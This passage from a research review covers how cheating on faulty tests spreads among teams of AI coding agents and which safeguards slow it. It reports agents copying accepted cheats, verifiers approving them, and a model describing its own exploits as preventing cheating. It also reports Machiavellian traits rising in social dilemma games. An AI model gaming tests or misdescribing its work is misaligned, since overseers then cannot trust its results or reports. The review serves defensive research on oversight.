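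Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules, judged by whether moderators let the comment stand. The notice raised that chance by about eight percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70%. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* suggests that participation may have risen because people who see the rules expect less abuse.

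The notice may still have made more work for moderators. If 70% more participation means 70% more comments, there would be 170 newcomer comments with the notice for every 100 without it. The number that followed the rules would rise from about 53 to 104, and the number that broke them from about 48 to 66.

Agents usually don't choose which tasks to join, so only the effect on conduct could carry over to them. Clearer rules reduced violations in the experiments by Okamoto and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. But Vaid ended every agent's instructions with the rule against cheating, and most agents running OpenAI models still copied accepted cheats.

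#### Repeating the instructions

Reminding an agent of its instructions can make matters worse. In the social dilemma games of *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, the researchers tried two kinds of reminder on agents that were playing against a malicious opponent and a benevolent one. One repeated the system prompt before each of the agent's turns. The other also restated the model's own traits, for example by telling it that it believed in treating people "with kindness and respect". The researchers restated a trait only if the model's answers had matched it at least 85% of the time before the game. For Llama-3.3-70B, scores changed as follows between the start and end of the game:

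| Trait | No reminder | System prompt repeated | System prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| Agreeableness | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Willingness to use social engineering | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Belief that the ends justify the means | +0.31 | +0.37 | +0.20 |

Restating the traits worked better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons across four models and ten traits. The method works without access to the model's weights, but only if the model starts with good traits.

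The repeated prompt contained no rule about how to treat others, so the experiment doesn't show that repeating an explicit rule would backfire. The benefit of restating traits may also be smaller than it appears, because the researchers took the reminders and the test questions from the same collection of statements. An agent that has just read that it values kindness may agree with similar statements without behaving any better.

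#### Keeping violations out of view

For hostile speech, removing violations seems to work better than answering them. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, recruited 180 people in Germany to comment on pictures about feminism, LGBT rights, refugees and poverty. The comments already in the thread differed between groups:

| Condition | Earlier comments |
|---|---|
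| Unmoderated | Two friendly, two neutral, two hostile |
| Hostile comments removed | Two friendly, two neutral |
| Only friendly comments kept | Three friendly |
| Hostile comments answered | One friendly, one neutral, and two hostile with replies such as "this is a prejudiced judgment" |

Participants were significantly less likely to write hate speech when the researchers had removed only the hostile comments. Removing the neutral ones as well did not reduce hostility further. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter suggest that people in such forums respond more to what others do than to what others disapprove of. However, with only about 45 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the disapproving replies. Participants also didn't know that comments had been removed, so the experiment can't show how people react to visible censorship or to losing their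 own comments.

Cheng and colleagues propose a milder version, in which a site hides troll comments and ranks constructive ones first. They did not test it, and they warn that if the ranking uses votes, people whose comments get downvoted may go on to write worse ones. They suggest showing positive feedback publicly and keeping negative feedback private.

The agent experiment closest to ranking is by Hu and colleagues, who added honest solutions to the work that agents passed on. Cheating then declined instead of growing. Nobody has tested deleting rejected cheats from a shared record, and Vaid leaves this to future research. His Experiment 16 suggests that deleting a cheat before other agents read it would prevent most cheating by gpt-4.1, but that many gpt-5.6-luna agents would still cheat.

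If deletion leaves only honest code that failed the test, agents may also infer that honesty isn't rewarded, as they seem to have done in Experiment 13. An operator could replace the deleted code with a short explanation that the test is faulty and that reporting it is the right response. This is only a proposal, although the honest teammate's message in the study by Ozer and colleagues worked in a similar way.

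A system could also avoid approving the cheat. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with a second grader that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Neither study tested whether its recommendation slows the spread. Someone has to write and maintain the hidden tests, and a mistake in them would make the system reject honest work.

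### While a violation is in view

#### Warnings from teammates

A warning in the team chat was the most effective measure that Vaid tested. In Experiment 6, gpt-5.6-luna agents saw an unlabelled cheat, and 54 of 84 cheated. When an honest teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, only 18 of 84 did. In Experiment 10, the record held the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated:

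| Warnings in the chat | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| One | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Two | 2 of 80 (3%) |

The last figure is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so two warnings may not have eliminated cheating.

Warnings also helped in the networks of 256 agents in Experiment 14. On the problem where cheating spread, it reached 30% after three rounds when the 64 planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. The silent networks had started at 11%, so warnings seem to have kept cheating from growing without removing the cheating that arises anyway. Each figure covers 764 agents, but they came from only four networks, so the result is less certain than it would be with 764 independent agents.

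Vaid planted the honest agents and arranged for them to give warnings, so these experiments don't show how often agents would warn on their own. *Sanctioning hate*, an experiment on replies to hate speech, found that people were more likely to object to it if they had seen someone else do so. If agents behave similarly, one warning could lead to others, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Warnings can also do harm. A public warning in the DeepMind run named the general technique and may have helped it spread. Agents can also make false accusations, as they did in the reporting system that Ye and Steinhardt studied. A safer warning would name the broken rule and the faulty test without describing the technique.

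#### How acceptance weakens a warning

In Experiment 8, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid concludes that warnings largely fail once a team has accepted a cheat, so they should reach the team before then. He thinks this helps to explain why the whistleblowers in the DeepMind run couldn't stop the cheating.

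However, the warning may not have become much weaker. It multiplied the odds of copying an accepted cheat by 0.14, which implies that about 97% of agents would have cheated without it. Applying the same multiplier to the 64% who copied an unlabelled cheat in Experiment 6 gives 20%, the rate that Vaid found. On this calculation, the warning is about equally strong in both cases, but agents are much more likely to copy an accepted cheat to begin with. Vaid's pooled multiplier for chat warnings is 0.04, a stronger effect, so acceptance may also have made agents somewhat less responsive to warnings.

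None of these experiments varied the order of events. Agents read the warning and the acceptance label together, so if the system accepts a cheat after someone has warned about it, later agents will still see both. An early warning is therefore most useful when it reaches someone who can stop the system from accepting the cheat.

#### Notes and chat messages

A note in the shared record had almost no effect in Experiment 5. An honest agent had written ABORT and explained why in a note above its own code. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it. This may not mean that agents pay attention to a chat but not to notes in a file.

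Other results make that unlikely. The chat warning in Experiment 6 concerned an unlabelled cheat, which is easier to discourage. When the cheat had been accepted, 82% of gpt-5.6-luna agents still cheated after a chat warning, almost the same as the 81% in Experiment 17, where an admission that the test was faulty appeared in a note directly above the cheating code. The failed note, by contrast, gave the reason one agent had given up, and it was attached to that agent's code instead of the cheat. A warning in the record can probably work as well as one in the chat if it is attached to the violation.

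#### Teammates trained to argue for cooperation

An operator could also add an agent trained in advance to argue for good conduct. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested such "seed" agents in a game between two teams of five. In each round, the members of a team give their recommendations in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate with the other team or betray it. The researchers had a larger model play thousands of games, kept the turns in which it argued for cooperation on principle, and trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on them. They then placed one trained agent among four ordinary copies:

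| Fifth member of the team | Rounds in which the team cooperated |
|---|---|
| Another ordinary copy | 24.8% |
| Copy trained on general reasoning | 41% |
| Seed that can only announce its vote | 38% |
| Seed that can argue | 62.2% |

The seed's arguments therefore account for most of the increase. Likewise, the honest agents in Vaid's networks helped much more when they issued warnings than when they only set an example. But the increase varied widely between scenarios. In five runs of each, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computing power, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war.

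Some of the effect lasted after the seeds were removed. When the researchers replaced three seeds with ordinary copies in teams that had settled on cooperation, the cooperation rate fell from 100% to 82.5%. The remaining agents could still see the previous round's outcome, so they may have been following it.

Seeds work less well when agents meet only in pairs. In a second simulation, where agents traded with their neighbours, seeds had to make up about half the population before trade between ordinary agents improved. Seeding can also reduce cooperation, as when one agent trained to argue for betrayal cut it from 62% to 13% in a team of Llama agents.

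Hsing and colleagues did not test seeds against cheating, and cheating could be harder to prevent. In their game, both teams do better if both cooperate, so a seed can appeal to its team's own interest. On a task that no honest program can pass, an agent arguing for honesty has to persuade its teammates to accept failing the task rather than cheat.

### After agents have read or copied a violation

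#### Rejection without removal

Detecting a cheat does not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it, even when those agents run the same model as the reviewer that caught it. In Experiment 12, Vaid had a gpt-5.6-luna reviewer accept or reject each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Workers running the same model then saw these cheats in the record, nearly all labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 (34%) cheated.

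The reviewer's rejection may have reduced copying, since 64% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat in Experiment 6. But the experiments differed in other ways, so the gap in copying rates doesn't measure the reviewer's effect.

#### Review before work is passed on

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in a workflow where one agent plans and another writes the code. The planner had learned to cheat and often told the coder to cheat too. In one, self-review, the coder had to check whether its program solved the problem or only exploited the grader, and could rewrite it before submitting. This reduced cheating by every coder tested, but most still cheated on some problems. Self-review may be limited because models can excuse their own conduct. After training that rewarded cheating, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still called the tricks cheating when asked about them in general, but described its own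 use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

A separate verifier blocked most cheats. Every verifier tested reduced the number of cheats delivered when it sent rejected work back for revision, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero. But even those verifiers rejected some genuine solutions.

Such mistakes can also undermine the effort to stop the spread, because honest work dilutes the cheats that get through. Hu and colleagues show that a verifier changes the propagation factor to

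R with verifier = R × (share of cheats accepted / share of other passing work accepted)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems with justified cheats, R was 3.40. A verifier that accepts 20% of cheats and 90% of other passing work would lower it to about 0.76, so a small outbreak would die out. If the verifier accepted the same 20% of cheats but only 50% of other passing work, R would be 1.36 and cheating would still grow. The formula assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same, but they could get worse if the justifications in the code become more persuasive, as they did along the Gemini chains.

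#### Misleading test results

Telling verifiers that a submission had passed all its tests made most of them accept more cheats. Test results also misled agents in other roles. Hu and colleagues showed an orchestrator the earlier work and pass rates of four coders, then had it assign each task to one of them. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. In a team with a shared record, giving the cheating coder more tasks would also expose other agents to more cheats.

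Combining several agents' work is safe only if at least one of them has passed honestly. In another test, an agent read four candidate answers, one of them from a coder trained to cheat, and then wrote the team's final answer. When only that coder's candidate had passed, Claude Opus 4.7's final answer cheated up to 42.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's up to 34.5%. When an honest coder's candidate had also passed, no model's final answer cheated more than 1% of the time.

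#### Waiting, starting again and reversing approval

Cheng and colleagues suggest limiting how often people can post just after they leave a heated discussion, and letting them retract recent comments. They did not test either idea. Flagged comments on CNN.com tend to follow one another quickly, but this is only weak evidence that a waiting period would help, and the wait would also delay people who weren't angry.

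Waiting does not help if an agent's context stays the same. The closest equivalent to waiting is to start a new agent without the text containing the violation. When Vaid did this in Experiment 11, passing on only the first agent's notes, much less cheating carried over than in the continued conversations of Experiment 7. But the new agent also loses any useful information the notes leave out.

An operator can also withdraw approval of a cheat. In Vaid's Experiment 9, announcing a reversal and a penalty reduced copying, much as news of a fined office raised compliance among purchasing agents. But most agents in Experiment 9 still copied the cheat, so withdrawing approval is not an adequate substitute for keeping the cheat out of the record.

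### A checklist for a team with a shared record

Suppose a team of coding agents reads and adds to one record, and automatic tests decide which work is accepted. The operator could take these steps:

| Decision | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What to label | Label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests | Proposed |
| | Don't tell agents that passing the visible tests means acceptance | Tested by Vaid |
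| | Reverse any mistaken acceptance and announce it | Tested together with a penalty; partly effective |
| What to hide | Delete rejected cheats before other agents read them | Proposed |
| | Don't show test results to reviewers | Tested by Hu and colleagues; helped most verifiers |
| | Don't assign work on the basis of visible test results alone | Proposed |
| Who may warn | Let any agent warn the whole team | Tested with planted warnings |
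| | Attach the warning to the cheat, without describing the trick | Attaching a note tested; leaving out the trick proposed |
| | Send warnings to someone who can withhold acceptance | Proposed |
| After exposure | Move agents that have read a cheat to a fresh context | Tested only by comparing separate experiments |
| What to measure | Cheating after zero, one and several visible cheats, with and without each safeguard | Established method |
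| | How much honest work reviewers reject | Measured by Hu and colleagues |

The measurements show whether the safeguards are strong enough to stop an outbreak. For example, suppose each agent reads four submissions, and its chance of cheating is 2% after seeing only honest work and 40% after seeing one unlabelled cheat. The slope is 4 × 0.38, or about 1.5, so a small outbreak will grow. If a warning multiplies the odds of cheating after exposure by 0.14, the 40% falls to about 9% and the slope to about 0.3, so the outbreak will die out.

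If the system has labelled the cheat as accepted and 90% of agents copy it, the same warning would still leave about 56% copying it and a slope of about 2.2. The operator would then have to address the accepted label as well and repeat the measurement. If the record contains only passing work, the operator should use the propagation factor R instead of the slope, because honest failures no longer dilute the cheats. The test should also cover several of the team's own problems.
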